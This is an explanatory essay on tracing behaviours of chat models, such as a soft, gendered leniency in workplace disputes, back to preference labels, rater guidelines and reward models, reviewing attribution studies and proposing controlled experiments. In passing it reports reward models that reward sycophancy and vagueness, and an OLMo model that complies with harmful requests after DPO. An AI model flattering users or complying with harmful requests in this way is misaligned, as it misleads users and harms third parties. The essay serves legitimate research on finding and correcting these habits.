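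In one test, the researchers reversed every label in a set of human comparisons, so that the principles that explained them were ones a model would normally reject. They recovered a constitution from 65 of these pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on 66% of unseen pairs with this constitution and 27% without it.

One principle they tested, choosing the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information", resembles a preference for the soft answer. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, raters' choices matched this principle in 58.0% of the comparisons where it applied. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website compare models, the figure was 40.8%. The principle applied to only 10.2% of the Chatbot Arena data, barely above the program's usual cut-off. Disputes between colleagues are probably much rarer, so an investigator should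 extract them first and run the program on those alone.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder describes each difference using, on average, four of 32 features. A language model names the features by reading examples, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

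Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels. The first two stages don't use the labels, so a developer can check whether the answers differ in fairness before paying anyone to compare them.

In one dataset, some raters had written down their reasons. A language model judged that 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The active features therefore partly reflect what raters had in mind.

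Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of changing labels. Chatbot Arena's users disliked refusals, and refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, even when the request was toxic. The researchers flipped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs that showed this dislike most strongly, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%). This is much better evidence than a correlation, because only the labels had changed.

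### Estimating what each pair contributed

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training pair had counted slightly more, which saves retraining the model once for every pair. For a pair $d$, a model with weights $\theta$ and a small set of test comparisons, the estimate is

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d;\theta).$$

Here $\nabla \ell(d;\theta)$ describes how the error on the pair changes with the weights, and $\nabla L_{\text{test}}$ does the same for the test comparisons. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training error and accounts for how easily training moves the weights in each direction. A positive result means that giving the pair more weight would increase the error on the test comparisons. An investigator tracing side-taking would fill the test set with disputes in which the accurate answer is preferred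 whether the late colleague is a man or a woman. The pairs with large positive results would then be the ones that pull the reward model away from equal treatment.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence functions could find labelling errors they had planted. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Given one flipped and one untouched pair, influence functions ranked the flipped pair as the more likely error 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other scoring methods did so about 60% of the time. Side-taking is probably more like sycophancy than length, since recognising side-taking or sycophancy requires understanding the situation.

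The method also worked on the original labels. People who checked the 100 pairs with the worst scores for length judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. As few as 50 test comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the researchers took them from another dataset, the success rate was only 62%. They tested a reward model with 8 billion parameters and warn that the approximation may get worse in larger ones.

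*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts influence functions to DPO. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures a preference pair's effect on a concept instead of on particular answers. It finds that simple approximations work about as well with less than a tenth of the compute.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* gives the most complete trace so far, following an unwanted habit in OLMo 2 7B back to its training pairs. The model refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning but complied after DPO if the request also specified a format. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on both kinds of answer and averaged the difference. They then looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same way. In the best matches, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected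 one refused.

Retraining without the 30,000 best matches, out of 378,000 pairs, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. The largest reduction, 84%, came from leaving out the data produced by four of the twenty language models. The search cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a method based on influence and $500 for a language model that read every pair. Both alternatives did better than the search when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

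### When removing the data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on habits closer to fairness, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to rank 25,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples by their likely contribution to each habit, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random, with refusal the main exception.

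Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% of examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Models trained only on coding problems also developed the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides.

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned an assistant's manner before this stage, and that fine-tuning on almost anything brings out the whole manner at once. They fine-tuned a small add-on to the model with about 1% of the usual data, so a full training run might give different results. But their methods worked on a simpler problem. They trained the model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it misbehaved in 18.7% of its answers. A language model that read the data found 97% of the bad examples, and removing what it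 flagged stopped the misbehaviour entirely.

A model may therefore give the two colleagues a soft, both-sides answer that can't be traced to any particular batch of examples. Finding no responsible pairs doesn't rule out the guideline as the cause, since its effect could be spread thinly across the data or have entered through an earlier model's answers.

Finding suspicious pairs in the training data doesn't prove that they caused the disposition. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of samples from OLMo's post-training data, but found no corresponding direction among the changes in the model's weights. *Where do LLM values come from* adds that some example will rank as the most influential for any behaviour, and that the same dataset can contain pairs that teach the opposite. A ranking doesn't explain why the model learned one behaviour and not the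 opposite. To show that the suspected pairs matter, the investigator has to remove or relabel them, retrain the model, and show that this weakens the disposition more than removing the same number of random pairs.

### Testing the reward model on altered answers

If the labels do reward the habit, the reward model may have learned the habit itself or something that accompanies it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated these possibilities for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had been rewritten, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

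The reward models and AI judges disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. On average, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Such an imbalance can teach a reward model to treat the feature as a sign of quality. But the size of the imbalance didn't predict the size of the error. The reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time on jargon but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too.

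Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the models by taking pairs in which neither answer had the feature, adding it to the rejected answer, and training on the altered pairs. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It dropped by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models hadn't been overvaluing lists or sycophancy compared with people, so the correction went too far. Similarly, a developer who adds pairs that penalise leniency towards women, without first measuring how lenient the reward model is, could make it harsh towards them.

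For the late report, the investigator would take the blunt answer, have a model soften only the assignment of blame, and score both answers in each version of the dispute. Suppose the soft answer scores 0.9 points higher than the blunt one when the woman was late and 0.1 points lower when the man was. The versions are otherwise identical, so the one-point difference comes from whether the woman or the man was late.

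### Looking for the change inside the model

As a model reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a character trait. Lambert describes calculating it by averaging the activations over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that don't. According to Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, the method needs only the trait's name and a description in ordinary language.

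Researchers can also use the vectors to predict how fine-tuning on a dataset will change a model. They measure how much further the dataset's answers lie along a trait's vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts. *Persona vectors* reports that this difference predicts how strongly the model shows the trait after fine-tuning, and that it can flag individual training examples. Appleton (2025), in *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts*, gives correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between the vectors and the trait changes from fine-tuning.

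For side-taking, an investigator could build a vector from answers that excuse the woman and answers that judge by conduct. The explanation becomes more credible if the suspect training data lies along this vector and the model's activations moved in the same direction. But answers that excuse someone are usually also warmer and more hedged, so the vector might mostly capture tone. In *Where do LLM values come from*, the vectors for different values overlapped heavily, and a change in the model's refusal rate could explain much of what they predicted. The investigator should check whether vectors for warmth, hedging and refusal predict the change just as well.

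Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* predicts which behaviours DPO will strengthen from the concepts a model computes while reading roughly 260,000 preference pairs. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned. As a check, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the answers, which made the trained model mention goblins in about half of its replies on unrelated topics. Their method found the cause and removed the effect, but it only partly corrected the naturally occurring habits of inventing web links and praising nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire sells a product built on this technique, which presumably influenced its choice of case studies.

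### Why these tools stop at the data

Movva and colleagues divide the making of a preference dataset into three choices:

$$P(x)\;\cdot\;P(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\cdot\;P(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

Someone chooses the prompts, something generates the answers, and a rater picks one. The instructions for comparing answers affect only the last factor, and they share it with the raters. If rater $j$ supplies a share $w_j$ of the labels and $g$ is the guideline,

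$$P(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_j w_j\,P(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2,j,g).$$

A preference dataset can show which answers raters chose, but not why they chose them. Suppose raters chose the gentler answer in 60% of disputes where the woman was late. The guideline's clause about disadvantaged groups may have persuaded some of them. Or 60% of the raters may prefer gentler answers and would have chosen them under any guideline. Or a better model may have written most of the gentler answers, and raters chose them because they were better written. All three explanations can produce the same pairs with the same labels, so a tool that uses only the pairs can't distinguish between them.

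This problem affects real datasets. Movva and colleagues point out that raters for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received exactly the same instruction about starting conversations on values. Yet the answers in PRISM differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the question, while those in Community Alignment differed mainly in content. This is probably because 21 models wrote the PRISM answers, whereas a single model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote those in Community Alignment.

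In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest this happened because the answers brought up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it, which would explain the drop without a hidden rule. The raters' politics also seem an unlikely cause, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the centre or on the left.

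Findeis and colleagues give the same warning about their recovered constitutions, which may predict raters' choices without ever having guided them. Raters' written reasons narrow the possible explanations, but people often describe their own reasoning poorly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) offer another rival explanation in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesise that long exposure to distressing material makes raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, but they have no direct evidence for this from preference ranking. If they are right, a team moved from reviewing abuse to judging workplace quarrels might prefer the more comforting answer whatever its guideline said.

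### An experiment that changes only the guideline

To isolate the effect of a guideline's wording, a developer has to hold everything else fixed. All raters would judge the same prompts and answer pairs, including disputes with the sexes swapped and pairs that contrast a blunt answer with a soft one. The developer writes two guidelines that differ in a single clause, such as "do not demean women" and "do not demean women or men", then randomly assigns each rater from one pool to a guideline. Each rater sees only that guideline and doesn't know what the experiment is about. Both groups get equal training and the same quality checks.

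Adding a third group of raters, whose guideline has no fairness clause, would allow a test for overcompensation. If the model trained on their labels treats the colleagues equally, but the model trained under "do not demean women" excuses the late woman, the clause caused the leniency. Comparing only the two clauses would show that the wording matters, but not whether either clause made treatment less equal than it would have been without one.

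Raters who work together share supervisors, habits and working conditions, so their labels aren't independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each team, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Giving one guideline to each of two large teams would therefore be a poor design. Randomly assigning individuals within every team to a guideline spreads the shared conditions evenly over both guidelines.

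The developer then trains a model on each set of labels, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same settings, and repeats this with several seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. Measuring the result at each step shows how far the clause's effect travels:

- how often raters chose the soft answer for the late man and the late woman
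- how far the soft answer leads in each reward model, or in the implicit score under DPO
- how large a gap the trained models show in swap tests
- whether the gap also appears in disputes outside the training data, such as those between landlords and tenants

If the labels differ but the reward models don't, the relevant pairs were probably too few or too noisy. If the reward models differ but the assistants behave alike, training may have stopped before the difference in score had much effect.

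Comparing two models takes more data than testing one, because the gap in each model is uncertain. If verdicts differ in 10% of disputes for both models, detecting a 3-point difference between their gaps takes about 1,750 disputes instead of 870. The gap can also vary between training runs, so the developer needs several runs per guideline. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs that differ only in their seed, the developer would need about eight runs per guideline to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, however many disputes the test contained. With a standard deviation of 1 point, four would be enough.

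An AI rater would make the labelling far cheaper and remove the differences between raters, but the experiment would then test how that model reads the clause, and people may read it differently.

Even a clear result would show only that the clause can produce the habit with these raters and these answers. To explain the habit in a released model, the developer would also have to show that raters used the clause when labelling that model's data, and that removing or relabelling the affected pairs reduces the habit.

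### Keeping and publishing the records

Tracing a disposition back to a guideline requires mostly simple records. A developer needs every dated version of the guideline, including examples and answers given to raters in chat. For each label, it needs the date, an anonymous code for the rater, the team, the guideline version on the screen, and how the rater was assigned the task. For AI raters, it needs the exact prompt and model version. It also needs checkpoints from each training stage. A short reason for each label helps too, preferably with the clause the rater relied on.

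A developer with dated guidelines can learn something without an experiment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes in the labels around guideline updates, new model versions and changes of contractor policy. If raters choose the soft answer more often from the week that a clause about disadvantaged groups takes effect, and only in disputes that mention such groups, the clause is a likely cause. If the developer also changed contractors that week, the timing is weak evidence. A developer could strengthen this comparison by mixing the same few hundred pairs into the raters' work every month, so that changes in the prompts or answers couldn't explain a shift.

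Public datasets rarely contain enough information to trace a disposition back to a guideline. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they usually include the prompts, answers and labels, often with timestamps, but codes that reliably identify raters are uncommon, and records of how raters received their tasks are often missing. Community Alignment is better than most because it includes a code for each rater and written reasons for some of the choices.

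In 2026 the large companies publish much more about their aims than about their labels. OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec and Anthropic has published Claude's constitution, but neither document identifies the labels that raters produced under a given version. Outsiders can run swap tests on the companies' models, but they can't trace the results back through the checkpoints, pairs and raters.

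Olmo is the main exception among the models discussed here, because its developers have released the data and checkpoints from every stage. An outside team could take Olmo 3's public preference pairs, add disputes with the sexes swapped, have an AI rater relabel everything under two versions of a fairness clause, and repeat the DPO stage from the published checkpoint. This would measure the effect of one clause on a complete chat model, though it wouldn't show what happened at OpenAI or xAI.
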